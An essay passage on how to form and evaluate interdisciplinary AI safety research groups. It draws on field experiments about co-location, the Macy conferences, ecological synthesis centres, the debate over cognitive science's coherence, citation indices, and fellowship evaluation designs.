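Institutions can at least introduce researchers who don't know each other. It is hard to measure whether this helps, because people tend to go to meetings with those they already want to work with. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by assigning people to rooms at random.

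Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 for research on medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The events had 402 participants in total, and each night the researchers divided those attending between four rooms. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the others walked around, and after a break they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people who hadn't talked during the sessions because they were in different rooms could still find each other.

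Boudreau and colleagues then counted the pairs who appeared on the same application. Two people who attended on the same night had a 0.16% chance of applying together if they were in different rooms and a 0.28% chance if they were in the same room, an increase of 75%. Nineteen pairs who had shared a room applied together, and about 11 would probably have done so anyway, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs. In the basic analysis, it was significant only at the 10% level.

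The 402 participants spent 90 minutes each, or about 600 hours in total, which comes to roughly 75 hours for each extra pair of collaborators. That time is well spent if a pair goes on to do important work together, but the experiment didn't follow them that far. Reviewers scored applications from pairs who had shared a room no differently from other applications.

Sharing a room raised the chance of applying together from 0.35% to 0.94% among people who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer, but had no detectable effect on other pairs. The grant was meant to combine the knowledge of imaging specialists and clinicians, yet the sessions did no more for those pairs than for others. A founder who holds a reception open to every discipline may end up mostly introducing psychologists to other psychologists. Inviting people by problem might work better, since a psychologist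 and an engineer who both study how people check computer code already have something to discuss.

### Laboratories moved by asbestos

Scientists on the Jussieu campus in Paris had much longer to get to know new colleagues. After a 1996 report on its dangers, the French government banned asbestos from public buildings. A separate agency moved the campus's laboratories in five waves over 17 years while the buildings were cleaned. Laboratories often had to move at short notice and had little influence over where they went. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used the moves to study what happens when laboratories become neighbours for reasons unrelated to their research.

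He matched 39,527 publications to records of each laboratory's location. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. He compared each pair's collaboration before and after the move, and allowed for changes that affected the whole campus. In a typical year, 0.4% of all pairs published together. Pairs that moved into the same building became about 3.5 times more likely to do so.

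Collaboration wasn't rising before the moves, as it should have been if laboratories had managed to get rooms next to their favourite partners. It started to rise only about two years afterwards, though some of this delay must be the time it takes to finish and publish a paper.

The increase came mainly from pairs whose earlier papers had few keywords or references in common. This seems to contradict the Harvard result, where the gain was among people with the same clinical interest. Time may explain the difference. The Paris laboratories had years, while the Harvard participants had about a month to write an application. A month is long enough to find a partner who already understands the problem but probably too short to learn an unfamiliar subject. However, Catalini's estimates for similar and dissimilar pairs are imprecise, so the true effects could be the same for both.

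Separating laboratories had no significant effect on whether they worked together, which suggests that proximity matters most when they are looking for partners. An institution might therefore bring people together for a year or two and then let them return to their own departments. The drawback is that separated laboratories came to cite less of the same literature, while those in the same building gradually came to cite more.

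During the moves, laboratories worked more with their new neighbours, but their work with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by more, so the campus as a whole did not become more collaborative. A founder who moves a philosopher's desk next to the engineers should also consider that she may work less with her former neighbours. PIBBSS has moved from remote fellowships to shared offices, but three months may be too short for the slower kind of collaboration that developed in Paris.

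### Disciplines or distance

Many founders can't put everyone in one building, so they need to know how much of the difficulty comes from mixing disciplines and how much from working apart. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler's first study of this question, from 2005, covered 62 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation and is summarised in NESCent's reading list, *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Projects led by people from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but those led by people from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Meeting in person reduced this disadvantage slightly.

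*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 projects. Projects did better when researchers divided responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Researchers in projects with more universities did less of both, and those projects produced less new knowledge, fewer tools and less training for students. In the statistical analysis, the lack of coordination explained the disadvantage of involving several universities. This doesn't prove that more coordination would have improved the results, because researchers may also coordinate less when a project is already going badly.

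A third study covered 3,911 pairs of collaborators. According to NESCent's summary, pairs who had already done a project together had stronger working ties and less trouble with distance and disciplinary differences. At Harvard, too, having written a paper together predicted a joint application much better than having shared a room. But a new institution's most promising combinations of people may never have worked together. It could start them on a small task, such as reviewing an existing experiment, before asking them to spend a year on a project.

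Disciplinary differences may cause more problems in a large group. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* examined the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but, as the title indicates, size was riskier when members differed more. One possible reason is that the number of working relationships grows faster than the group does, from six among four people to 66 among 12. If most of those relationships cross disciplines, members have a great deal to explain to one another.

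### The Macy conferences

Researchers in different places can get some of the benefits of working near each other by meeting regularly. In the best-known attempt, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, an American medical charity, held ten conferences on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953. Each lasted about two days, and they took place twice a year at first and later once a year.

The foundation and the chairman, neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, invited about 20 regular members and a few guests. The members included mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, along with engineers, psychologists, psychiatrists and a philosopher. The foundation wanted conversation more than formal papers, and members interrupted speakers freely.

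They had a common subject in feedback, in which the result of an action affects the next action. Suppose a hand is 10 cm from a glass, and each movement corrects a fraction k of the remaining distance:

next error = (1 − k) × present error

Suppose a hand is 10 cm from a glass, and each movement covers k times the remaining distance. If k is 0.5, the error falls to 5 cm and then to 2.5 cm. If k is 2.2, the hand overshoots by 12 cm, then misses by 14.4 cm on the other side, and never reaches the glass. Wiener and two colleagues suggested that faulty feedback explains why some patients with brain damage tremble when they reach for things. An engineer could see the same fault in a badly adjusted gun-aiming device, and an anthropologist could look for it in two groups that keep answering each other's boasts.

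Common words also caused confusion. The mathematician Claude Shannon, a guest, measured the information in a message by how much uncertainty the message removes, regardless of its meaning. A fair coin toss carries one bit whether it decides who plays first or who goes to prison. The anthropologists and psychiatrists cared mainly about meaning, so the name "information theory" made the theory seem more useful to them than it was. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had started by talking as if the brain were a digital computer and had slipped into saying that it was one.

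The group published proceedings for its last five meetings, and its members helped spread the ideas of feedback and information through biology, psychology and engineering. It did not produce a joint theory or a programme of experiments. Wiener wrote his 1948 book *Cybernetics* himself, and he fell out with McCulloch and stopped attending before the series ended. When the foundation stopped paying for the meetings, the members had no staff, data or unfinished experiment to keep them together. They took the ideas back to their own disciplines, and two days of conversation a year may not have been enough to achieve more.

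### Ecologists with old data

The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis, founded in Santa Barbara in 1995 with NSF money, gave its groups a more definite task. Researchers proposed a question they could answer by combining existing data, and outside scientists helped choose the best proposals. A typical group of a dozen or so members met a few times over about two years, for several days each time. Most were ecologists, but groups also included statisticians, economists and people who managed forests or fisheries. The centre paid for travel and provided rooms and computing help, while members' employers continued to pay most of their salaries.

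One group mapped human damage to the oceans, and Benjamin Halpern and colleagues published the result in 2008. They divided the sea into small squares and gave each square a score:

impact = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢ × Eⱼ × μᵢⱼ

Dᵢ is the intensity of a human activity, such as shipping or a kind of fishing. Eⱼ is 1 if a kind of ecosystem, such as a coral reef, is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight μᵢⱼ is experts' estimate of how badly that activity harms that ecosystem. If shipping has an intensity of 0.5 and a weight of 1 on a reef, and fishing has an intensity of 0.8 and a weight of 2, the square scores (0.5 × 1) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.1. With 17 activities and 20 ecosystems, no one person could have supplied all the numbers. But a fisheries scientist could provide one D without knowing much about coral, because the formula already specified where her number would go.

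Stephanie Hampton and John Parker, who analysed the centre's groups in 2011, found that groups published more if they met in person more often, and also if they included somebody who worked at the centre. Groups with members from more institutions did better, the reverse of what Cummings and Kiesler found, so good support may overcome the difficulties of distance. These are correlations, though, and groups that are getting results have more reason to meet again.

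When a group finished, its travel money and meetings ended, but its papers and often its combined data remained available to others. The centre survived the end of its core NSF funding by finding other sources. A working group in AI safety could copy much of this arrangement, but its task would be harder. Ecologists and statisticians already agree about a good deal, and much of the data on how people use the latest models does not exist yet.

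### Talking about hidden assumptions

The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, which began at the University of Idaho and is now based at Michigan State University, tries to bring out disagreements about evidence before they damage a project. Its philosophers and scientists have run workshops for hundreds of research teams. Team members rate how far they agree with statements about research, such as that good research must test a hypothesis, or that nobody should accept a result until someone has repeated it. They then discuss the statements for an hour or two, with a facilitator who mostly stays out of the argument, and rate them again afterwards.

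The ratings matter less than what people say about them. Two researchers may agree that a result needs repeating, then discover that one means rerunning the program with a different random starting point and the other means recruiting new participants at another university. An AI safety team could write its own statements to rate, such as "A finding about one model tells us something about the next" and "Simulated users can replace real ones". Both would probably start an argument. If a psychologist's colleagues believe the second statement, she should learn that before they design the experiment.

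Evidence for the method comes mainly from participants, most of whom report that the workshop helped them understand their colleagues' views. Ratings also change between the beginning and the end, but this may be because team members understand each other better or because the junior members have learned what the professor thinks. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned teams to a workshop and then compared their research. Even so, a three-hour workshop takes a team of four only 12 person-hours, so a founder could reasonably try it on weak evidence.

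### Trading without agreeing

Researchers may not have to resolve all their differences to work together. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared groups of physicists to peoples who trade with each other although they disagree about what the goods mean. Such peoples often develop a pidgin, a simple language with just enough words to trade. Galison called a place where research groups cooperate in this way a trading zone.

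One of his examples is the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. The physicist Julian Schwinger could fully describe the electric and magnetic fields inside a piece of equipment, but his calculations were of little use to an engineer who wanted to know how much of a signal would get through. Schwinger learned to express his results as simple circuits, which the engineers could combine with the rest of their design without having to master his theory or teach him how to build a radar set.

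Similarly, a theorist and a psychologist could trade the error rate ε in Irving's proposed proof about AI debate. They can disagree about what human judgement is, as long as they agree on which questions to ask and which answers count as errors.

Galison's historical evidence shows in detail how some successful groups cooperated, but he didn't compare them with similar groups that failed for lack of a common language. The idea of a "trading zone" is also so flexible that it could describe almost any collaboration after the fact. A limited language can mislead, as the word "information" did at the Macy conferences.

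Someone who knows the language of two disciplines may help them work together. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and then tested whether he could pass for one. He and a physicist answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist. He couldn't do the physicists' research, but he could talk about it well enough to explain it to others. His case is exceptional and took decades of practice, so it doesn't show how quickly other people could learn to do this. Still, an institution might benefit from keeping a few people who spend much of their time translating between disciplines, even if they publish less.

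### A year-long group on over-trust

The group and numbers in this example are invented. A psychologist, a machine learning researcher, a philosopher and a mathematician want to know when people over-trust a model. They keep their jobs and give the group one day a week for a year. The psychologist and the machine learning researcher have already written a paper together. A half-time research assistant runs the experiments and manages the data.

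The obvious definition is that people over-trust a model when they accept a wrong answer. The philosopher objects that somebody who accepts an answer from a model that is right 99.9% of the time may have been sensible and unlucky. The group therefore asks when checking would have been worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that an answer of this kind is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of checking and d the share of errors that a check would catch. Checking is worthwhile if:

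p > c / (d × L)

Suppose a check takes two minutes and a mistake takes 40 minutes to repair. If checking catches every error, people should check whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If it catches only half, the threshold is 10%. If a model is wrong 8% of the time, a user who accepts its answers unchecked is over-trusting it in the first case but not in the second.

Each member now has something the others need. The machine learning researcher estimates p by running the model on thousands of questions with known answers, and the psychologist measures how often people check and how many errors they catch. The mathematician works out what happens if errors are concentrated among the answers people are least likely to check, because the risk could then be much larger than an average of 8% suggests. The philosopher has to say whose loss L should include, since a doctor who doesn't check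 a model's advice may save herself time but harm her patient. He also has to decide whether a user who couldn't have known p can be blamed for ignoring it.

The group holds a two-hour video call every two weeks and meets in person three times. Each stage has to produce something all four members can use.

| Month | Meeting | What the group must have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three days in person, including a discussion of hidden assumptions | A one-page question, a list of terms and a written agreement on credit |
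| 3 | One day by video | A definition, tested on 20 example cases |
| 6 | Three days in person | Results from a pilot with 40 people, and a decision to continue or stop |
| 9 | One day by video | Data from the main experiment |
| 11 | Three days in person | A draft paper and a public set of questions, answers and results |
| 12 | None | The finished paper and data, after which the group disbands |

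The list of terms doesn't allow "trust" on its own, so members have to write "acceptance of unchecked answers" or "reported confidence" instead. These phrases are clumsy, but they stop members from arguing about different things.

The pilot shows whether participants understand the task, but it is too small to answer the group's main question, whether a polished explanation makes people less likely to check an answer. The psychologist calculates that she needs about 350 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% checking without the explanation to 30% checking with it. Paying 700 people £5 each costs £3,500, much less than the assistant's salary.

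Their shared product is the public set of questions and the rule for deciding whether someone over-trusted the model. Other laboratories could use both on later models, but would have to measure p again for each one. All four members co-author the paper that introduces the questions and the rule.

In the first month, before anyone knows which part will be most successful, the team agrees how to divide the rest of the credit. The psychologist is first author of an article on the experiment for a psychology journal, and the machine learning researcher is first author of a conference paper on the model's errors. The philosopher writes about the definition alone, as people in his discipline usually do. The mathematician is used to alphabetical author lists, which a psychology hiring committee could misread, so every joint paper states who did what. If somebody leaves, they keep credit for the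 work they finished.

The group also decides in advance what failure would look like. In month 3, each member privately classifies the 20 cases as over-trust or not. If all four agree on fewer than 15, they revise the definition and try 20 new ones. If they still agree on fewer than 15, the experiment has no clear question to answer. Another bad sign is a call in which each person reports on their own work and nobody asks for a change. It is also a bad sign if the psychologist could publish her experiment without the others' contributions, or if the machine learning researcher suggests replacing the participants with simulated ones because recruitment is slow.

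The group stops in month 6 if the members haven't agreed on a definition or if the pilot participants still can't follow the task after one redesign. The members then write a short public note on what went wrong, finish any individual papers worth finishing, and return the money for the main experiment. A group that continues past month 6 still ends in month 12. New neighbours in Paris took two years to start publishing together, so the four members may well want longer. To get more time, they have to apply again with a new question, and any of them can decline without explaining why.

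## Judging whether the institution works

Four people who meet every two weeks soon find out whether they need one another. A centre with 12 researchers is harder to judge, because it will produce papers and seminars even if its disciplines don't work together. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about whether the disciplines in their own field do. Their dispute is useful to a founder because the two sides accept many of the same numbers but still disagree about whether the field succeeded.

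### Four measurements of cognitive science

In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Núñez, Allen and colleagues asked whether the field had become a single science of the mind. They used two indicators from publications and two from institutions.

| Indicator | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' departments | 1,020 articles in the journal *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology had more than half of the affiliations, computer science 8.5%, neuroscience 7%, philosophy 3% and anthropology 1% |
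| Citations | The journals with citation links to *Cognitive Science* in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Psychology dominated, philosophy and anthropology were almost absent, and the number of journals fell by 23% |
| Training of professors | The doctorates of professors in cognitive science departments | Many had trained in psychology and none in anthropology, and the mix varied between universities |
| Undergraduate courses | Degree requirements at about 33 North American universities | Only eight (24%) required more than half of the coursework to be explicitly about cognitive science |

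*Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science* (Coltheart, 2023) includes most of the publication figures but disputes what they mean. The course figures come from a chart that the Cognitive Science Society (2025) reproduced. Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field" and that psychology had largely absorbed its research.

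The indicators measure two different problems. Bender (2019) points out in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* that the publication data show too little diversity, while the institutional data show too little coherence. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. For example, an editor who recruits more anthropologists makes a journal more diverse, but its authors will probably find it harder to agree on a theory. A centre's director therefore needs to assess separately whether one discipline dominates and whether the disciplines combine their work.

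A percentage is also more informative with a comparison. In *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, Abburu and Mukherjee (2024) compared cognitive science journals with psychology journals between 2012 and 2022. Psychology departments supplied 57% of first authors in the cognitive science journals and 59% in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, a difference that was not statistically significant. Authors in both fields also chose similar keywords, though computational modelling was more prominent in cognitive science. Both percentages are probably too low, because they did not count departments with names such as "Psychological and Brain Sciences" as psychology. But they applied the same rule to both fields, so the similarity is still striking.

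### Whether anyone wanted unity

Núñez and colleagues assumed that the founders of cognitive science wanted a cohesive subject with integrated theories. For *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (2019), Gentner asked two of the people who started the field's society and journal, Don Norman and Allan Collins, about this. Norman replied that he had never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said he hadn't thought about it. He and his colleagues had seen that AI, psychology and computational linguistics were working on related issues and wanted a journal where the three fields could interact.

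These two people were recalling events from 40 years earlier, and Gentner had sent them the critical article along with her question. The journal's subtitle, which has been "A multidisciplinary journal" since 1977, is better evidence. However, the Sloan Foundation's committee did propose a common aim for the field in 1978, though researchers can share an aim without sharing a theory.

Gentner also argues that a single theory would have harmed cognitive science. In the field's early years, most researchers described thought as the manipulation of symbols. When others proposed neural networks in the 1980s, the two sides attacked each other fiercely, but both could publish in the journal and speak at the conference. A field that had already settled on symbols might have shut the newcomers out. She compares cognitive scientists to people with different native languages who gather to solve a problem.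 Each can learn one or two of the other languages, but they won't invent a common one. The best exchanges will probably involve two or three disciplines at a time.

Gentner agrees with Núñez and colleagues that psychology has become too dominant in cognitive science. Researchers who submit a paper to *Cognitive Science* choose one or more fields for it. Between 2002–2006 and 2015–2019, the share of submissions that included psychology fell slightly, from 78.0% to 70.7%, but the share that included AI or computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. Gentner wants reviewers to stop demanding an experiment on people in every paper. A mixed AI safety centre is likely to have the opposite problem, with machine learning reviewers expecting psychologists to present a new algorithm.

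Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objected to the citation analysis by Núñez and colleagues because it used a statistical method that sorts journals into a tree. A journal with equally strong links to psychology and linguistics has to go on one branch or the other, so the method can't show that it connects the two. Schunn also noticed that in the same results the core cognitive science journals had become a tighter group by 2014 and moved further from the traditional cognitive psychology journals. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychology was simply absorbing them.

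He was less worried than Núñez and colleagues about the varied courses and departments. Introductory physics is mostly more than a century old and undisputed, while psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting. A small department can't be strong in six disciplines, so it makes sense for one to specialise in linguistics and another in neuroscience. Variety also protects the field, because a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt only some departments. This is a good argument for letting AI safety centres differ from one another, but it doesn't justify a centre whose own members have nothing in common.

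Bender examined the society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes collections of articles on chosen subjects, and found that 13 of its 42 collections between 2009 and 2018 included some anthropology. The journal's editors recruit work from outside the mainstream, and Bender is committed to bringing anthropology back into cognitive science. Her count is therefore better evidence of what editors can achieve if they try than of what researchers do without encouragement.

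She also found reasons to distrust the original indicators. The American Psychological Association has more than 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association about 10,000, so equal numbers of authors from each would be surprising. One article in *Cognitive Science*, on how people in Madagascar understand death, cites 51 sources. More than half are anthropological, but only two appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books and elsewhere. A count based on journals would miss nearly all of that influence. It would also miss ideas so successful that people forget which discipline they came from.

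In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) reject the criteria altogether and consider the field thriving in research and education. *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, another of the 11 commentaries, accepts that the account may be accurate but argues that the field is healthy and has taken a different path from the one its founders expected.

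Núñez and colleagues defended their verdict in *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* (2020), basing it on the difference between the two ways of combining disciplines. They wrote that cognitive science began as multidisciplinary and has stayed that way. They repeated that it has no coherent core of concepts and no consistent curriculum, and that its disciplines are out of balance. They also suggested that, after half a century, researchers might reconsider what they want the field to be.

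If the founders only wanted a place for several disciplines to meet, the lack of a common theory is not a failure. The dominance of one discipline still is, because a meeting place needs several disciplines to take part, and Gentner and Bender both accept that psychology is too dominant. A founder can avoid the dispute over a common theory by writing down at the start which kind of work the institution is for. A centre working on Irving's proof about AI debate has failed if its theorist and psychologist never agree on an assumption about human judges, while one that only runs experiments on judges doesn't need that much agreement.

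### Counting authors or reading papers

Authors' departments are easy to count, but the count can overstate or understate how many disciplines a paper uses. Coltheart's example is a 1968 paper on why some sentences are hard to understand, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the psychologist Merrill Garrett and the linguist Thomas Bever. The paper took its theory from linguistics and its experiments from psychology, and used no philosophy. Three psychologists could also write a paper that relies heavily on linguistics, and a count of departments would include only psychology.

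Coltheart read all 131 papers that *Cognitive Science* published in 2021. He judged that 77 (59%) drew on at least two of the field's six main disciplines and that the other 54 drew on only one. All 131 used psychology. Linguistics was the next most common, appearing in 38 of the 77 mixed papers, followed by AI in 26 and philosophy in 18. Anthropology appeared in only six.

The 100% deserves some suspicion, because he was the only reader and he wanted to show that psychology belongs at the centre of the field. He admits that other people might reach slightly different numbers. Drawing on a discipline is also a fairly low bar, because a paper can borrow one idea from philosophy and still not interest any philosopher.

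The method would suit a centre better than a whole field. A centre that publishes 15 papers a year could ask two outsiders from different disciplines to read them separately and answer a stricter question about each: could the team have reached this result without the second discipline? If the readers disagree about more than a few papers, the question isn't clear enough yet. The reading would take each of them a few days, and the director would learn more from it than from a year of attendance figures.

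### What the Rao–Stirling index measures

Funders with hundreds of grants can't read everything, so they may want a number. The Rao–Stirling index, which Leahey and colleagues calculated for single articles, can also describe a whole centre:

index = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

Here pᵢ is the share of references in discipline i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between disciplines i and j, which is one minus their similarity. "Ordered" means each pair enters the sum twice, once in each order.

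Suppose computer science and psychology are 0.6 apart, computer science and mathematics 0.3, and psychology and mathematics 0.8. If half of a centre's references are to computer science and a quarter to each of the others, the index is:

2 × (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.325

If computer science has 90% of the references and the others have 5% each:

2 × (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.085

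Both centres could truthfully advertise three disciplines, but the second is mostly a computer science centre, and the index makes this obvious.

It can't show whether researchers from different disciplines talk to each other. Suppose ten computer scientists and ten psychologists share a building but never read the other group's papers. Each group cites the same amount of work, all from its own discipline. The centre as a whole scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, almost as much as the first centre above, although every paper scores zero.

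An evaluator can catch this by also calculating the index for each paper and taking the average. If a quarter of the papers, all of similar length, drew equally on both disciplines and the rest stayed within one, the average would be 0.075, while the figure for the whole centre could still be 0.30. Even the average can overstate how well a centre integrates its disciplines, because a psychologist may write a paper's introduction and an engineer the rest, each with their own references, without either changing the other's mind.

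The index is also a bad target. With the distances above, a centre split evenly between psychology and mathematics would score 0.40. The first centre could therefore raise its score by dismissing all its computer scientists, which is unlikely to improve its AI safety research.

### Unusual combinations

It is tempting to assume that a more unusual mixture produces better research. Brian Uzzi and colleagues tested something close to this in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), with 17.9 million papers from across the sciences. They looked at every pair of journals in each paper's references and compared how often papers cited the two journals together with how often this would happen by chance:

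z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The expected count came from shuffling the citations by computer many times while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Suppose the shuffles produce an average of ten papers that cite a certain pair of journals, with a standard deviation of four. If 50 papers actually cite the pair, z is 10 and the combination is conventional. If only two do, z is −2 and the combination is unusual.

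Each paper has many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues used the middle of its range to measure how conventional the paper was overall, and the lowest tenth to see whether it contained anything unusual. The most successful papers were highly conventional for the most part, with a few unusual combinations added. About 9% of such papers were among the 5% most cited, compared with about 2% of papers that were neither very conventional nor unusual in any part. Teams were more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar work.

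This suggests drawing modestly on a second discipline. A paper on AI debate might have 36 references to machine learning and four to research on how people fall for bad arguments. Its Rao–Stirling index would be only 0.108, but it would resemble the papers that did well in Uzzi and colleagues' study more closely than a paper with references split evenly between two distant fields would.

This evidence warrants caution. Uzzi and colleagues measured pairs of journals, and an unusual pair can come from a single field, such as two psychology journals. Good scientists may also be better at finding useful sources outside their field, in which case adding surprising references to a mediocre paper won't help it. And a highly cited paper about AI safety may not have made any system safer.

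### Did the centre help, or did it choose well?

Research centres, like famous universities, have successful members partly because they attract people who were likely to succeed anyway. *Superstars in the making?* (2018), by Susan Biancani and colleagues, found that interdisciplinary research centres at Stanford tended to attract faculty who were already productive, so part of the difference between members and other faculty existed before they joined. The study also linked joining to later gains.

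An invented example shows how much this can matter. Members of a centre publish six papers a year and their colleagues outside it publish 3.5, so the centre seems to add 2.5. But the members published five a year before they joined, which cuts the apparent effect to one. Over the same period, the colleagues went from three to 3.5, perhaps because everyone in the university was publishing more. That leaves half a paper a year:

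(6 − 5) − (3.5 − 3) = 0.5

Even this may overstate the centre's effect, because people often join when their careers are taking off. If they have just won a large grant, for example, the grant could explain the extra half paper. A careful evaluator would check whether members' output was already rising faster than their colleagues' in the years before they joined.

Training programmes are harder to judge, because most of their fellows have no long record to compare with, and ratings like those from PIBBSS's mentors can't replace one. Reports also tend to include the most information about alumni who stayed in touch. And a programme that chooses its measures of success after seeing the results can nearly always find one that looks good.

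### Following the people who just missed

A programme could learn much more from the applicants it rejects. Suppose 200 people apply for 20 fellowships, and the selection panel scores and ranks them all and keeps the list. The people ranked 20th and 21st are probably very similar, except that only one gets a fellowship. Two years later, an evaluator compares the ten fellows ranked 11th to 20th with the ten rejected applicants ranked 21st to 30th. If six of the fellows and five of the rejected applicants are working on AI safety, most of those six fellows would probably be doing so without the fellowship.

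A single cohort is too small for this comparison. Suppose the true rates are 60% for people above the line and 40% for people below it, which would be a large effect. An evaluator would need roughly 95 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten people per side in each cohort, that would take nearly ten cohorts. Several programmes could get an answer much sooner by asking the same questions and pooling their results.

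Admission also has to follow the ranking. If mentors can pick whomever they like from the shortlist, as PIBBSS's mentors could in 2024, the people below the line may differ from those above it in ways that the scores don't capture. A programme could solve this by accepting the top ten applicants and drawing the other ten at random from those ranked 11th to 30th, whom the panel can barely tell apart. The lottery adds no expense, and it removes the small difference in quality that a strict cutoff would leave between 20th and 21st place. Some applicants will dislike it, so the programme should announce it in advance.

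Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey, so the programme can pay them for their time and check publications and job pages for those who don't reply. Many rejected applicants will have joined another fellowship, which makes the comparison more useful to a funder who wants to know what this programme adds beyond existing ones. But the result applies only to people near the admission cutoff. A brilliant applicant might have succeeded without help, while someone ranked 150th might have gained a great deal or nothing.

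To see whether the mix of disciplines survives, the evaluator should record each applicant's home discipline and report results separately for each one. A programme might keep 60% of its fellows in AI safety but lose every psychologist. If there are only three or four psychologists a year, the group is too small for a percentage to be useful, so the evaluator should call them and ask why they left.

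Funders can use the same method for research projects. In its first round, the Alignment Project funded 60 teams and turned down another 41 that it had shortlisted. Both groups had the same help with their proposals, so the rejected teams make a good comparison group. In three years, an evaluator could check how many of the rejected teams did the research anyway, and whether the funded teams were more likely to produce results that needed two disciplines. The evaluator could use the panel's scores to focus on proposals near the funding cutoff.

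A single centre has no such line, but its director can at least compare it with the founders' other serious option, such as separate grants to the same researchers. The director can write down beforehand what the centre should achieve that those grants would not.

### A scorecard for one, three and seven years

The scorecard below is for a centre with about 12 researchers. The thresholds are judgement calls. A founder can change them before the work starts but shouldn't afterwards.

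| Review | What the centre should have | Redesign if | Close if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | A written question, researchers in every discipline it requires, and one finished joint pilot | One discipline holds more than 70% of the research posts, or members can't say what they need from one another | The host blocks essential hires and no other host will take the centre |
| Three years | At least three results that two outside readers agree needed more than one discipline, and one outside group using a result | Most papers could have come from a single department, or junior staff from the smaller disciplines leave without work their home discipline recognises | No result needed the mixture, even after a redesign |
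| Seven years | At least one decision about training, testing or releasing a model that a company or government changed because of the work, and former staff in good jobs in several disciplines | The research is good but its original question no longer matters | Nobody outside can name a decision it affected, or single-discipline groups do the same work as well for less |

The 70% figure is roughly the share of psychology submissions that worried Gentner. A centre could have a good reason to exceed it, such as needing many engineers to run its models, but its director should have to give that reason. Citations aren't used as a measure at one or three years because work that mixes disciplines may take longer than that to attract attention.

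A negative result can count towards the three. Suppose a psychologist shows that people's errors follow a pattern that an AI debater could exploit, and the theorist then abandons an assumption. The centre hired them to influence each other's work in this way. A paper that reports both a proof and an experiment shouldn't count if neither affected the other, however many citations it gets.

Reviewers should ask outsiders about the centre's influence before they ask its staff. A director may sincerely believe that a company changed a test because of the centre's paper, when the company's engineers had already planned the change. Reviewers get much better evidence from an engineer who can name the paper and say what the team would have done without it. Some decisions will be confidential, so reviewers may have to accept a private account and publish only a summary.

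Redesign should mean an observable change, such as replacing the director, moving two posts to another discipline or ending a project. The panel should then review the institution again after a year. Closure can be right even when the researchers are good at their jobs. If a psychologist and an engineer each do excellent work that never involves the other, both may be better off in their own departments, where the same salaries would pay for the research without the cost of a centre.

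Seven years is a long time in AI research, so a founder who expects the important decisions within five years should bring the last review forward to the fourth year and accept weaker evidence, such as a company trying out a method it has not yet decided whether to adopt.
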